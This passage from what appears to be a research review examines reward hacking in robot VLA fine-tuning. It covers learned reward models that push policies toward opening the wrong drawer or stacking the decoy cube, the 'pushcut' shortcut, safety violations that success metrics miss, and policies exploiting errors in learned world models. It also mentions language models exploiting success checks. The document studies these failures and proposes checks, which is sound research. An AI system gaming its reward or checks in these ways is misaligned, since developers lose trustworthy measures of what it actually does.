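Real scores vary within each outcome, so Luo and colleagues used the full set of 512 scored attempts and chose $\beta$ to match the reward gain seen in training. For Robometer, the tilt predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. In the eight runs, they rose by 10.0 and 10.2. For completion, it predicted that wrong-object failures would fall by 2.5 points, but they rose by 1.9, a change small enough to be noise. The tilt is a first approximation because it can only reweight what the cloned policy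 already did, whereas PPO can create new behaviour. PPO also aimed for a fixed size of update in these runs instead of penalising the total distance from the cloned policy.

Gentler optimisation doesn't solve the problem either. In the study that began from a policy with earlier reward training, success had risen by 1.1 points at the first checkpoint and by 8.4 at the last, while wrong-object failures had risen by 0.7 and 3.8. Stopping early would have limited the rise in these failures, but also the gain in success.

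### Two checks that miss the fault

Developers commonly check that a reward model separates successes from failures and that the policy succeeds more often as training goes on. Robometer passed both checks on the drawer task.

The usual measure of separation is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. On the cloned policy's attempts, Robometer's AUROC was 0.850. Against wrong-object failures alone it was only 0.539, but these made up just 72 of the 424 failures. The overall figure is a weighted average:

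$$0.850 \approx \tfrac{72}{424}(0.539) + \tfrac{352}{424}(0.914).$$

Robometer's overall AUROC would still have been 0.76 if it had ranked every success below every wrong-object failure. A model can therefore have a respectable overall AUROC and still fail completely on wrong-object cases, which are the ones that matter.

Success rose because there were so many other failures to turn into successes. A developer could have noticed the problem only by counting wrong-object failures or by comparing the result with completion training, which raised success by 4.5 points more over the eight runs. But a developer who could measure completion would have little need for a learned reward.

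This also limits what we can conclude from the correlation Lee and colleagues found between the reward's accuracy and the policy's task success. A reward that increases both successes and wrong-object failures looks useful by that standard.

Luo and colleagues exposed the fault more directly by changing the instruction. They asked Robometer to score the images from 3,584 drawer recordings under other instructions. With "pick up the cup", the average score was around 0.01 for every outcome. With "open the top drawer", recordings in which the robot had opened the middle drawer, as originally instructed, averaged 0.75, while those in which it had opened the top one averaged 0.60. Robometer could tell a drawer task from a cup task but not one drawer from another. RoboReward-8B had the same problem, with averages of 4.91 and 4.83 out of 5. Many VLAs make a similar mistake, carrying out a scene's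 usual task even when given a new instruction.

It is unclear why the training examples with mismatched instructions failed to prevent this. The two videos in each of Robometer's mismatched pairs come from different tasks and probably differ in much more than the object, so the model can often detect the mismatch without identifying which drawer the instruction means. This explanation fits RoboReward-8B less well, because its training included near-miss instructions for the same video. Luo and colleagues recommend training on examples that apply the same action to another object in the scene. RoboReward-8B's result suggests that many such examples may be needed, unless very few of its near misses were of this kind.

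Wan and colleagues suggest another safeguard, in which a developer uses a panel of verifiers that played no part in training to score the policy before and after, and reports how much of the gain appears in the panel's scores. This should catch faults found in only one reward model, but not a fault that all the models share. If RoboReward-8B had been on the panel, it would have given the wrong drawer a high score, since it gave the cloned policy's successes and wrong-object failures the same average score, 0.95.

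### Predictions about stacked cubes

If the tilt is a good explanation, it should also predict when wrong-object failures will not increase. Luo and colleagues tested this on a stacking task in which the robot must put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. They had cloned the policy from 48 demonstrations, half of which stacked the target and half the decoy.

This policy mostly chose its cube by position (A or B). With a near-red decoy, 74% of the stacks in one scene used the cube at A before the cubes swapped places, and 78% did afterwards. In another scene, the figures were 17% and 23%. When the policy became more likely to reach for B, it therefore stacked the cube at B more often, whichever cube that was, and the other cube less often. Since wrong stacks and correct stacks were replacing each other, the relevant comparison is between their mean rewards.

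With the near-red decoy, Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from position B, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues fixed the following predictions before training and ran Robometer training three times for each.

| Target's position | Decoy colour | Predicted change in wrong stacks | Wrong stacks before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | near-red | increase | 20% → 69% |
| B | near-red | no increase | 18% → 0% |
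| A | near-red or blue | no increase | 18% → 0% |

When the decoy was blue, Robometer's scores depended more on which cube the robot had stacked. The policy chose one position for both decoys, and the combined scores for the two colours favoured the target's position, so the last prediction differs from the first even though the target stood at A in both. Training on the true reward eliminated wrong stacks in the case where they had risen to 69%.

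The same reward model and cloned policy produced either 69% wrong stacks or none, depending only on which cube stood where. A developer who had tested only the favourable arrangement would have seen success rise to 88% and might have concluded that the reward was sound. Even that 88% is hard to interpret, because the target always stood at B in training and testing. A policy that had learned only to take the cube at B would have done as well as one that recognised the red cube. Swapping the cubes in the test would distinguish the two policies.

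The predictions also depended on knowing which outcomes compete. With the target at B, wrong stacks averaged 0.52, well above the mean of 0.34 over all attempts, so the rule for the drawer task would have wrongly predicted an increase. Luo and colleagues avoided this error by first studying how the policy chose its cube, which requires more judgement than the simple formula suggests.

### Gaming with the policy's weights frozen

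A learned reward can bring back gaming even if the cloned network stays the same. A diffusion policy's movements depend on its starting noise. In further experiments, Luo and colleagues froze the network and used PPO or GRPO to train a small selector to choose among 24 fixed noise sequences. Wrong-object failures clearly increased in 11 of 20 such runs.

Stacking gives the cleanest examples because its frozen network was trained only by cloning. The reward came from LIV, an older model that measures how well the final image matches the instruction. With a blue decoy present, wrong stacks increased in all four runs. In one run, they rose from 18 to 53 out of 64, and correct stacks fell from 15 to 2. A selector trained on the true outcome got 55 correct stacks from the same frozen network. The cloned policy could therefore do the task well, but optimising the learned score favoured its wrong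 behaviours. Best-of-N selection, which picks among sampled actions while the robot runs, similarly depends on a score.

The results on the drawer task were just as stark, though the frozen network there had already been trained on rewards. Wrong-object failures increased in all five Robometer runs. In one, the average score rose from 0.30 to 0.79 while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54. Success fell because strong optimisation depends on the highest scores, and most of those belonged to wrong-object failures. When Luo and colleagues ranked 20,992 attempts made by this starting policy and the policies fine-tuned from it, 13 of the top 16 had opened the wrong drawer. A developer would at least notice this kind of gaming, since success goes down.

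LIV produced no clear increase in wrong-object failures in any of six drawer runs, and Robometer produced one in only two of five stacking runs with the near-red decoy. The tilt predicted these differences fairly well. Across the 26 settings where Luo and colleagues could calculate it, the rank correlation between predicted and measured changes was 0.89 for wrong-object failures and 0.79 for success. The tilt fits better here than in full fine-tuning because the selector can only reweight a fixed set of behaviours.

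### Checking a reward before training

The same reasoning gives developers a check they can run before any optimisation. They run the cloned policy, label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure, and score all the attempts with the candidate reward. If wrong-object failures have a higher mean score than competing outcomes, training will probably make them more common. One training run used 5,040 attempts, but Luo and colleagues used only 120 to 512 for this check. On a physical robot, a person could label that many from video.

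The check made the right prediction in all nine of their fine-tuning studies, and they had fixed seven of the predictions in advance. It was also more informative than the usual accuracy measure in the selector experiments. Across the five drawer settings with Robometer, the gap between the wrong-object mean and the overall mean correlated at 0.80 with the measured change in wrong-object failures, compared with 0.10 for the AUROC for successes against wrong-object failures. But five settings are very few, and all nine studies come from one team working on two tasks.

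A more basic limitation is that the check finds only failures the evaluator has already thought of. An evaluator who labels only wrong-drawer attempts won't discover that the reward model also gives high scores to attempts in which the arm blocks the camera's view of the cabinet. The check also can't cover behaviour that the cloned policy never shows. The arm that learned to flip a brick might have passed such a check if its starting policy had never flipped one.

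### Putting the other objects back

If the check fails, the developer has to change the reward, for example by training a separate success classifier on labelled outcomes. Luo and colleagues did this with 384 labelled drawer attempts, and training on the classifier's output raised success by 15.8 points with no increase in wrong-object failures. But this approach needs the labels that a general reward model is supposed to make unnecessary.

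Their other remedy needs no labels. After each simulated attempt, they copy the state of the simulator, return every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position, and render the eight images again. Robometer then scores the edited images. If the robot opened the upper drawer, the edited images show that drawer where it began, so the attempt no longer looks like progress. On the drawer task, the average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, while the average for successes changed little, from 0.64 to 0.61.

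Training on this re-rendered reward raised drawer success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by 1.9 points, almost the same changes as training on completion produced. In the stacking arrangement where Robometer had produced 69% wrong stacks, this reward produced none, and success rose from 19% to 82%. On the physical arm, policies trained this way succeeded in 18.3% of trials and opened the wrong drawer in 10.8%.

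Luo and colleagues also checked that the rendering was not responsible. When they re-rendered the images without moving anything back, wrong-object failures still increased. They tried a simpler rule too, which gave no reward if any unnamed object had moved by more than 1 mm. On the drawer task, 85 of the cloned policy's 88 successes broke this rule by moving another drawer, and training on the rule cut successes to 25 out of 512.

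The re-rendered reward requires a simulator and a list of the objects the instruction names. It also hides side effects. The program puts the upper drawer back before scoring, so the reward model can't penalise a robot that damages it while opening the middle one. The share of executions that opened the upper drawer, whether or not the task succeeded, rose by 4.7 points under this reward, about as much as under the completion reward. So the method fixes the mistake about which drawer to open, but it doesn't teach the robot to leave the other one alone.

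### A reward that rises without any success

On the drawer task, Robometer recognised that the robot had opened something. A general vision-language model not trained to give rewards can make cruder mistakes. Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, gave such a model a generic task description and asked it whether a simulated robot had assembled a nut. The model often reported success too early. In their examples from pick-and-place tasks like this one, it did so as early as the pick-up. When they trained a policy on these judgements alone, with five random seeds, the predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task.

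This fault is easier to detect than the one in the drawer experiment, because anyone watching the robot can see that it isn't succeeding. In both cases, though, training appears to go well when judged only by the predicted reward.

Gumbsch and colleagues improve the reward by rewriting its instruction. They cut a few successful demonstrations into clips that end at different moments, and a person's labels show which clips reach success. Another vision-language model then looks at the errors and proposes a new instruction, which they keep if it does better on

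$$\text{TNR} + 0.01\,\text{TPR}.$$

TNR is the fraction of unfinished clips that the reward model correctly rejects, and TPR is the fraction of finished clips that it correctly accepts. TPR has a small weight because they worry much more about false positives. With so little weight on TPR, an instruction that makes the model reject everything already scores 1 out of a possible 1.01, and the search can get stuck there. They therefore repeat the search from several starting points and choose the best result.

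The rewritten instructions reportedly improve policy learning in simulation and on a real arm. But the clips all come from correct demonstrations, so the negative examples show the right task partly done and never a wrong task completed. An instruction could score perfectly on these examples and still leave the model unable to tell two drawers apart.

### Evidence from VLAs

In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) ran a test on a full-sized VLA. They took $\pi_{0.5}$ after supervised fine-tuning and trained it further with PPO on long simulated tasks, using several rewards.

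| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| RoboReward-8B | 53.4% |
| Robometer | 57.4% |
| Wu and colleagues' own progress model | 58.9% |
| Simulator's reward | 60.7% |

As in the drawer results, the simulator's reward did best. RoboReward-8B left the policy slightly worse than before. But Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per reward, and the standard deviations over five evaluation seeds were between 1.2 and 3.3 points, so most of these differences could be noise. They also didn't count wrong-object failures, so the two-point gain under Robometer could have come with fewer such failures or many more.

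They are somewhat reassured that their progress model separated good states from bad ones better after training (AUROC 0.950) than before (0.874). But this is an aggregate figure, and the same kind of figure hid the wrong drawers, so it leaves the question open.

Wan and colleagues, whose survey covers work up to early July 2026, describe research on optimising robot policies against learned verifiers as "largely undeveloped". For now, the case for expecting the effect in VLAs rests mostly on the tilt. The tilt applies to any policy, but its result depends heavily on how the policy behaves before fine-tuning. Suppose a reward model scored outcomes as Robometer did on the drawer task, and $\beta$ were again 0.5. If a VLA acted on the wrong object in only 1% of attempts, with success still at 17.2%, fine-tuning would raise the wrong-object rate to about 1.9%, which a developer might accept.

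The result would be worse for a VLA that often ignores its instruction. When Fang and colleagues gave $\pi_{0.5}$ new instructions in familiar scenes, it did the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. Under the same assumptions, fine-tuning would raise these rates to about 16% and 71%. The wrong-object failures would come from a shortcut that the policy learned by imitation, and the learned reward would make them more common.

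## Fine-tuning on measured task completion

In the drawer experiment, training on the simulator's measure of completion added far fewer wrong-object failures than training on Robometer, so the gaming there was caused by the faulty reward, not by reinforcement learning alone. In one sense this has to be true in general, because if a reward captured everything the designers wanted, no policy could raise it by doing something they didn't want.

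A simulator's measure of task completion is rarely wrong, but it usually covers only part of what the designers want. The question is therefore how much gaming is still possible when a policy trains on it.

### What a success predicate reads

A success predicate is a true-or-false test on the state of the simulated world. For "put the bowl on the plate", it might check that the bowl touches the plate and that their centres are within 5 cm of each other. The program runs this test and gives a reward of 1 if the attempt passes and 0 otherwise. Wan and colleagues note that developers use the same kind of test to score benchmarks, to filter automatically generated demonstrations and to supply rewards. If developers use one predicate for all three, an error in it can affect the training data and the policy, and the benchmark won't reveal it.

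The bowl predicate would accept a bowl that the robot dropped from a height, or one that knocked over a glass on its way. If the program ends the attempt as soon as the predicate is satisfied, a bowl that was about to slide off would also pass.

Every passing attempt earns 1, so the exponential tilt raises the rates of proper and improper passes by the same factor. Suppose a cloned policy passes in 30% of attempts, 28% properly and 2% improperly. If training raises the pass rate to 90%, the predicted rates are 84% of attempts for proper passes and 6% for improper ones. Improper passes are still one in fifteen of all passes, but they happen three times as often. That share could rise if the improper method is easier to repeat, which is a real possibility in the next experiment.

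### Reinforcement learning with one bit of reward

Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *SimpleVLA-RL*, fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT that outputs actions as tokens, which lets it sample different actions for the same image. They first trained it to imitate demonstrations, then applied GRPO with a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise. They gave no credit for intermediate steps and used no learned reward model.

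If one attempt in a GRPO group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about 2.6 and each failure's is about −0.4, so training responds strongly to a rare success. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, there is nothing to compare, so Li and colleagues discarded the group. They also made the policy's choices more random during training, allowed larger increases in the probability of unlikely actions, and left out the KL penalty, partly because it might stop the policy from finding new behaviour.

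| Tasks | Success after cloning | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, 50 demonstrations per task | 91.0% | 99.1% |
| LIBERO, one demonstration per task | 48.9% | 96.9% |
| RoboTwin 1.0, four two-armed tasks | 39.8% | 70.4% |
| RoboTwin 2.0, twelve two-armed tasks | 38.3% | 68.8% |
| Four tasks on physical arms | 17.5% | 38.5% |

Li and colleagues did all the training for the physical arms in simulation and ran 50 trials of each task on the hardware. The gains are large for such a simple reward, but they depend on what the policy could do beforehand. In the 2025 preprint of *SimpleVLA-RL*, a model trained on no demonstrations of five RoboTwin 2.0 tasks never succeeded at them, so it earned no reward and learned nothing. With 100 demonstrations per task, reinforcement learning raised average success from 7.3% to 25.4%, and with 1,000, from 28.2% to 50.4%.

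### Pushing the can instead of lifting it

In one of the RoboTwin 2.0 tasks, the robot has to move a can next to a pot. In every demonstration, the robot grasps the can, carries it over and sets it down. After reinforcement learning, the policy pushed the can across the table instead. It also learned to push in tasks where it had to put one object to the left or right of another. Li and colleagues call this "pushcut", short for "push-driven shortcut". They welcome it as a more efficient solution and explain that it could emerge because grasping and pushing earn the same 1 point.

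Pushing probably replaced grasping because it worked more often, since success earned the same reward either way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the policy pushes in 5% of attempts, and that pushing succeeds 80% of the time and grasping 30%. Suppose also that training can change how often the policy chooses each method but not how reliable each one is. With a KL penalty of weight $\beta = 0.1$, the odds of pushing grow by a factor of $e^{(0.8-0.3)/0.1}$, or about 148, and pushing rises from 5% to 89% of attempts. Without the penalty, the best policy always pushes. Measured success on the can task rose from 28.1% to 61.2%, but the paper's main text doesn't report how much of this came from pushing.

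Whether pushing is specification gaming depends on what the designers wanted.

| What the designers wanted | Verdict on pushing |
|---|---|
| The can ends up next to the pot | Legitimate solution |
| The robot picks up the can and sets it down next to the pot | Gaming in the narrow sense |
| The can ends up next to the pot, with nothing spilled or knocked over | Gaming only in attempts that spill or knock over something |

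Pushcut, as Li and colleagues report it, seems to be a legitimate solution on this benchmark. The preprint gives the objective as transporting the can to a position beside the pot, and the developers were pleased with the result, as AlphaGo's were with Move 37. Most people who asked for a cup to be placed to the right of a plate wouldn't mind if someone slid it there, though the word "place" in the other tasks might suggest lifting.

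One could object that the demonstrations were part of the specification, and that all of them showed grasping. This is weak evidence that anyone wanted grasping, because a demonstration has to use some method even if nobody cares which. But the objection has some force if the developer relies on demonstrations to convey unwritten requirements. If the can is open and full of paint, an operator will lift it without being told to. A policy that copies the operator closely will also lift it, whereas a completion reward is the same whether the policy lifts or pushes the can. Imitation has this advantage even when the reward correctly measures where the can ended up.

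A tester could measure how much has been lost by telling the fine-tuned policy to "pick up the can and set it next to the pot", or by fixing a low strip of wood to the table between the can and the pot. A policy that can still grasp, and that chooses a method to suit the situation, should pass both tests. If the policy keeps pushing the can, a developer who needs lifting should add it to the predicate, for example by requiring that the can was at least 3 cm above the table at some point. The developer should also check how that height is measured, because of cases like the arm that flipped a Lego brick.

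### Where reinforcement learning generalises better

In Pushcut, a completion reward changed a behaviour that the demonstrations had taught correctly. The same kind of reward might also correct mistakes learned through cloning, such as shortcuts. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, compared fine-tuning OpenVLA by cloning with fine-tuning it by reinforcement learning. A simulated arm had to put one of 16 objects on a plate, with 16 possible table surfaces and varied positions.

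One set of policies cloned 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, a program that computes the arm's path. Using more, up to 64,000, brought no further improvement. The other set started from a model that had cloned only 140 demonstrations and was then trained with PPO. The reward was 1 point for placing the object plus 0.1 for grasping and holding the correct one, so it wasn't purely for completion. On unseen objects and tables, PPO overtook the best cloned policy after about 400,000 steps in the simulator. The 16,000 demonstrations contain roughly 300,000 steps, so PPO's advantage doesn't seem to come from much more data.

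Liu and colleagues then tested changes in vision, semantics and execution. The vision tests used new tables or laid distracting textures over the image. The semantics tests used new objects, receptacles or wording, or added a second object or receptacle. The execution tests changed the positions of the object and plate, changed the robot's starting pose, or moved the object during the attempt. The table shows each group's average success rate over three random seeds.

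| Test | Cloned | Reinforcement learning | Relative drop, cloned | Relative drop, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| Vision (5 tests) | 64.2% | 76.6% | 18% | 18% |
| Semantics (7 tests) | 54.0% | 72.8% | 31% | 22% |
| Execution (3 tests) | 39.8% | 78.3% | 49% | 17% |

The reinforcement-learning policies succeeded more often in every vision test, by 7 to 16 points, but they were also better at the task to begin with. Unfamiliar images reduced the success rates of both kinds of policy by the same proportion, so Liu and colleagues' description of the two methods as comparable in vision is true only of the relative drop.

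In the execution tests, when the object moved during the attempt, the cloned policies succeeded 28.6% of the time and those trained with reinforcement learning 74.5%. The motion planner's demonstrations never showed a recovery from such a change, and in Liu and colleagues' examples the cloned policy carried on despite being in the wrong place. During reinforcement learning, the policy's own mistakes take it to unfamiliar positions and reduce its reward, so it can learn to recover. This is good evidence that trial and error reduces the harm from covariate shift. But the study covers only pick-and-place in simulation, and human demonstrators might have shown more recoveries than a motion planner does.

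### Shortcuts that the reward can't see

The case for reinforcement learning as a cure for shortcuts is weaker. Liu and colleagues' training scenes only ever had one object on the table, so a policy that ignored the object's name and picked up whatever it saw would have earned the full reward. The tests with two objects show how this training affected instruction-following.

With one familiar object on the table, the cloned policies grasped it in 92.2% of attempts and the reinforcement-learning policies in 97.4%. With a second familiar object added, correct grasps fell to 79.7% for the cloned policies and 82.3% for the reinforcement-learning ones. Both kinds of policy were using the instruction, since a policy that ignored the object's name would grasp the right one only about half the time. But the rate fell by 15 points for the reinforcement-learning policies and 12.5 for the cloned ones,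 so training on the reward hadn't made policies any better at choosing between familiar objects. The reinforcement-learning policies succeeded more often in this test (75.0% against 61.5%) mainly because of what they did after the grasp.

When the objects were unfamiliar, adding a second one lowered the reinforcement-learning policies' scores by 12.5 points and the cloned policies' scores by 16. The difference slightly favours reinforcement learning, but it could easily be chance because the standard deviations for the two-object tests are 3 to 5 points.

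Li and colleagues report a more encouraging result on LIBERO-Goal, the suite whose ten tasks share one scene. They started from a model that had cloned one demonstration of each task, then trained it further on nine of the ten, either by cloning or by reinforcement learning. They repeated this three times, each time holding out a different task. Further cloning reduced success on each held-out task to zero, while reinforcement learning raised it by 5 to 15 points. This suggests that reinforcement learning is less likely than further cloning to destroy the instruction-following that a policy already has. It isn't evidence that the model could follow an entirely new instruction, because it had already seen one demonstration of each held-out task.

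These results fit the rule that a completion reward penalises a shortcut only when following it leads to failure somewhere in training. This may be why RIPT-VLA, which Wan and colleagues describe as training on the same kind of one-bit reward, did no better than the cloned OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Plus.

### Completing more tasks without becoming safer

Reinforcement learning's wider experience may also have a drawback. In Liu and colleagues' training runs, the reinforcement-learning policies covered more of the workspace and turned the gripper in more ways than the cloned policies, which kept close to the motion planner's paths. Liu and colleagues believe this explains much of the reinforcement-learning policies' success in the execution tests. But an arm that moves more widely has more opportunities to hit something, and a predicate that checks only the object's final position won't penalise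 collisions.

Wan and colleagues write that, across benchmarks that check safety separately from success, "policies that complete more tasks are not safer". They give no source for this claim, though just before it they cite SafeVLA-Bench, which reports task success and constraint satisfaction separately. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), another benchmark in their survey, supports a more cautious version of the claim. Its audit of seven robot models, including $\pi_0$, $\pi_{0.5}$ and OpenVLA, on LIBERO and a set of simulated kitchen tasks found that higher success does not necessarily mean safer execution, and that successful attempts can still contain violations.

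Their method checks the whole attempt instead of its last moment. One rule, written in a logic for sequences of events, is

$$\Box\big(\text{grasped} \rightarrow (\text{stable grasp}\ \mathbf{U}\ \text{released})\big).$$

The box means "at every moment" and $\mathbf{U}$ means "until", so whenever the robot grasps an object, the grasp must stay stable until the robot releases it. Other rules forbid collisions, letting go of an object before it is fully inside a cabinet, and touching a clean bowl after touching raw food. A program tracks the simulator's state and records each violation, how long it lasts and whether the robot recovers.

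Huang and colleagues divide violations by the number of times a rule applied, because a more capable robot has more chances to break it. Suppose one policy grasps an object in 20 of 100 attempts and drops it 4 times, while another grasps it in 90 and drops it 9 times. The second is safer per grasp (10% dropped against 20%), but it drops more than twice as many objects. The rate per grasp is the right measure for comparing the skill of two policies, but a person whose glasses the robot is moving will care about the total.

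The better way to test whether completion training makes a policy less safe is to run the same safety checks on one policy before and after fine-tuning. An audit of different models can't establish this, because the models differ in their data and architecture as well as their success rates. Even if safety were unrelated to success across all seven models, training one of them on completion might still improve or worsen its safety. *MANIGUARD* (2026) has a suitable design for the before-and-after comparison, because its monitor assesses safety separately and never interrupts the attempt, so a violation doesn't affect whether the robot goes on to complete the task.

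The drawer experiment provides one such comparison. Training on completion increased both clean successes and successes that pulled the upper drawer further open. There is less evidence that robots learn to seek out improper passes by exploiting the success check. According to Wan and colleagues, researchers have so far shown this behaviour only in language models on reasoning tasks.

### Success on a physical robot

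Training on a physical robot requires another measure of completion, and Wan and colleagues describe two systems that rely on people. In HIL-SERL, an operator watches the robot during reinforcement learning and takes over to correct it. The robot reached near-perfect success on precise tasks within a few hours. ConRFT replaces the predicate with a classifier trained on human-labelled demonstrations. ConRFT also combines cloning with reinforcement learning and gradually gives the reward more weight, so the demonstrations should still influence how the robot does the task, at least early on.

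A person who labels attempts directly, as in Amin and colleagues' work, can mark an attempt that spilled the paint as a failure even if nobody wrote a rule about paint. They must be able to see the spill and know that it matters. A classifier trained on such labels is a learned reward model, so it needs the same check before training as Robometer.

Adding safety rules to the reward can create new problems. Some methods reward a policy for the margin by which it satisfies a rule. Wan and colleagues give the example of a rule that the gripper must close within 25 cm of the table. Closing at 5 cm earns more than closing at 20 cm, although both obey the rule, so a policy trained on the margin would learn to go lower than the rule requires.

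A developer can instead enforce the rule outside the reward. Wan and colleagues describe a safety layer by Thumm and Althoff that allows an action only if the arm could still stop before a nearby person comes within its reach, and otherwise stops the arm. The policy can't earn reward by breaking this rule, because the layer blocks the action first. In simulation, the layer also improved the learned policy, since collisions no longer ended training attempts early. The layer protects only against the danger it was built for, so an arm that stops in time for people can still push an open can of paint across the table.

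## Fine-tuning inside learned world models

The completion rewards in the previous section all scored attempts carried out in a physics simulator or on a robot. Attempts on a robot are slow, and someone has to reset the scene and watch for accidents. A physics simulator avoids these problems, but engineers have to build it, and it rarely matches the real workplace. Several groups therefore fine-tune VLAs inside a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what the cameras would see after a given action.

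*HaWMPO* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical learned world model, a video generator adapted to take robot actions as input. It receives the first frame of the attempt, the four most recent frames and the policy's next eight actions, and generates the next eight frames. The policy then chooses new actions based on the generated frames, and the cycle repeats. A 512-frame attempt takes 64 predictions, and after the first, the four most recent frames are all generated by the model.

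Training also needs a reward. Usually a separate classifier detects whether the generated frames show success, though some world models predict the reward along with the frames. GRPO or a similar algorithm then updates the policy as it would in a simulator.

### When the model ranks two policies wrongly

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines what can go wrong. Let $J_M(\pi)$ be a policy's expected total reward in the real environment $M$, and $J_{\hat M}(\pi)$ its expected total in the learned model $\hat M$, with the same reward function in both. The learned model is exploitable if the available policies include $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

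$$J_M(\pi) > J_M(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\hat M}(\pi') > J_{\hat M}(\pi).$$

The paper's appendix gives a simple example. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for every step it holds a cup, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so holding the cup for ever is worth 10. In reality, a firm grip never slips, while a light grip has a 10% chance of slipping at each step. The learned model swaps these two probabilities.

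| Policy | Value in reality | Value in the learned model |
|---|---|---|
| Always grip firmly | 10 | 5.3 |
| Always grip lightly | 5.3 | 10 |

The lower value is $1/(1-0.9\times0.9)$. The learned model is wrong about each grip by only 10 percentage points per step, but training inside it would lead the robot to choose the light grip. The reward function is correct in both columns.

This kind of reversal is almost unavoidable when there are many policies to choose from. If the policy set contains an open set, any learned model that ranks the policies differently from reality is exploitable, unless all the policies have the same value in the model or in reality. Restricting the set to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies doesn't prevent this.

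Skalse and colleagues' theorem about rewards has the same form, but their proof doesn't carry over, because expected reward is linear in the reward function but not in the transition probabilities. The new proof also compares the directions in which value increases, but in the space of policies instead of visit counts. If the directions differ anywhere in the open set, the two rankings put some pair of policies in opposite orders, as they did for rewards. If the directions agree throughout the set, they agree for all policies, because a policy's value is a ratio of polynomials in its action probabilities, and the two rankings are then the same.

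The paper finds no general guarantee that a safe but imperfect model exists when the set of policies is finite. Its counterexample is less worrying than this suggests, because every possible transition model in that task ranks the three policies correctly.

### Exploitation recast as reward hacking

The paper also proves that every case of model exploitation can be rewritten as a case of reward hacking. The proof keeps the real environment and constructs a second reward from the difference between the two policies' visit counts. In the cup example, this second reward is positive for the light grip, even after the cup has fallen, and negative for the firm one. It therefore ranks the two policies in the opposite order from the original reward.

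The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose one reward counts the steps with the gripper closed, another counts the steps with it open, and the only two policies are keeping it closed and keeping it open. The rewards rank these policies in opposite orders, so they are hackable. But neither total depends on what happens to the objects, so no mistake about consequences could reverse either ranking.

For a developer, the two problems still need different repairs. Someone who inspected the cup robot's reward would find nothing to correct.

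### How far ahead a model can safely predict

Since small reversals may not matter, the paper also defines a tolerance $\varepsilon$ and counts only pairs of policies on which reality and the model disagree by more than $\varepsilon$ in each direction. Let $\delta$ be the largest total variation distance between the real and predicted next state, over all states and actions. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, no such pair exists as long as the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ is at most

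$$H(\varepsilon,\delta)=\frac{(1+\varepsilon)+\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)^2+4\varepsilon/\delta}}{2},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount per step, 0.9 in the cup example. If the developer tolerates a reversal worth one step's reward ($\varepsilon=1$), an error of 10% gives a safe horizon of about 4 steps, and an error of 1% gives 11. A horizon of 300 steps would need an error of about 1 in 90,000.

These figures are for the worst case, in environments with finitely many states, and nobody can measure $\delta$ for a video model over every possible scene. The formula is more useful for comparing possible improvements. Making the model ten times more accurate extends the safe horizon only about threefold, so shortening the imagined attempts may be easier than improving the model.

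### A grasp that exists only in the video

In robot training, the underlying fault is usually called hallucination. *WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a systematic mismatch between imagined and real outcomes. In its main example, the generated video shows a successful grasp, but the robot misses when it performs the task. The paper attributes the mismatch to small errors in generated frames, which feed into later predictions, and to training, which moves the policy towards actions that were rare in the world model's training data.

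Liu, Bai and colleagues (2026) found in *World-VLA-Loop* that existing models are especially prone to this on near misses. Cosmos-Predict 2 often generated a success even when the gripper was slightly out of place. Liu and colleagues therefore collected about 50 successful and 50 failed recordings per task, emphasising near misses, and used them to adapt a model pretrained on 35,000 simulated recordings. The adapted model's video showed the right outcome in 88.5% of test recordings, and its predicted reward was right in 87.25%.

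An overall rate like this doesn't separate false successes, which a policy could exploit, from other errors. Suppose a policy actually succeeds in 20% of attempts, and the model turns 12% of the policy's failures into successes and makes no other errors. False successes are then 9.6% of all attempts and about a third of the imagined successes, and training would reinforce them along with the real ones.

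Liu and colleagues' model predicts both the video and the reward from the same internal features. They consider this more reliable than using a separate classifier. It should keep the reward consistent with the video, but if the video shows a grasp that wouldn't happen in reality, the reward will probably be wrong too.

### Starting closer to the difficult part

Jiang and colleagues shorten some of the imagined attempts by starting them from recorded frames just before the point where the policy usually fails, so the world model doesn't have to generate the earlier frames. They call these keyframe-initialised rollouts. On two LIBERO suites, where the simulator stands in for reality, the cloned policy succeeded in 50.0% of attempts. Training in the world model raised this to 79.7% without keyframe starts and 82.5% with them.

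Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) extended the idea in *WoVR+* to a physical task in which two arms pack a phone into a box in four stages, over about 700 steps. When they replayed recorded actions in the world model from the beginning, objects drifted or vanished, and the model increasingly overestimated how often the later stages succeeded. Predictions that started from recorded frames at each stage stayed closer to the real results. They then fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ in several ways and tested each policy on the whole task in 20 physical trials.

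| Where imagined attempts started | Reward | Success on the robot |
|---|---|---|
| No imagined training (cloned policy) | none | 30% |
| Beginning of the task | whole task | 50% |
| Beginning of the task | each stage | 55% |
| Keyframes for the last stage only | last stage | 50% |
| Each stage, as often as full attempts reached it | each stage | 20% |
| Each stage equally often | each stage | 75% |

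The 20% result shows that short predictions aren't enough. That policy also trained on short attempts, but it had less practice at the last stage and completed it in only 4 of the 18 trials that reached it, compared with 15 of 16 for the best policy. So fewer hallucinations alone can't explain the gain from 55% to 75%.

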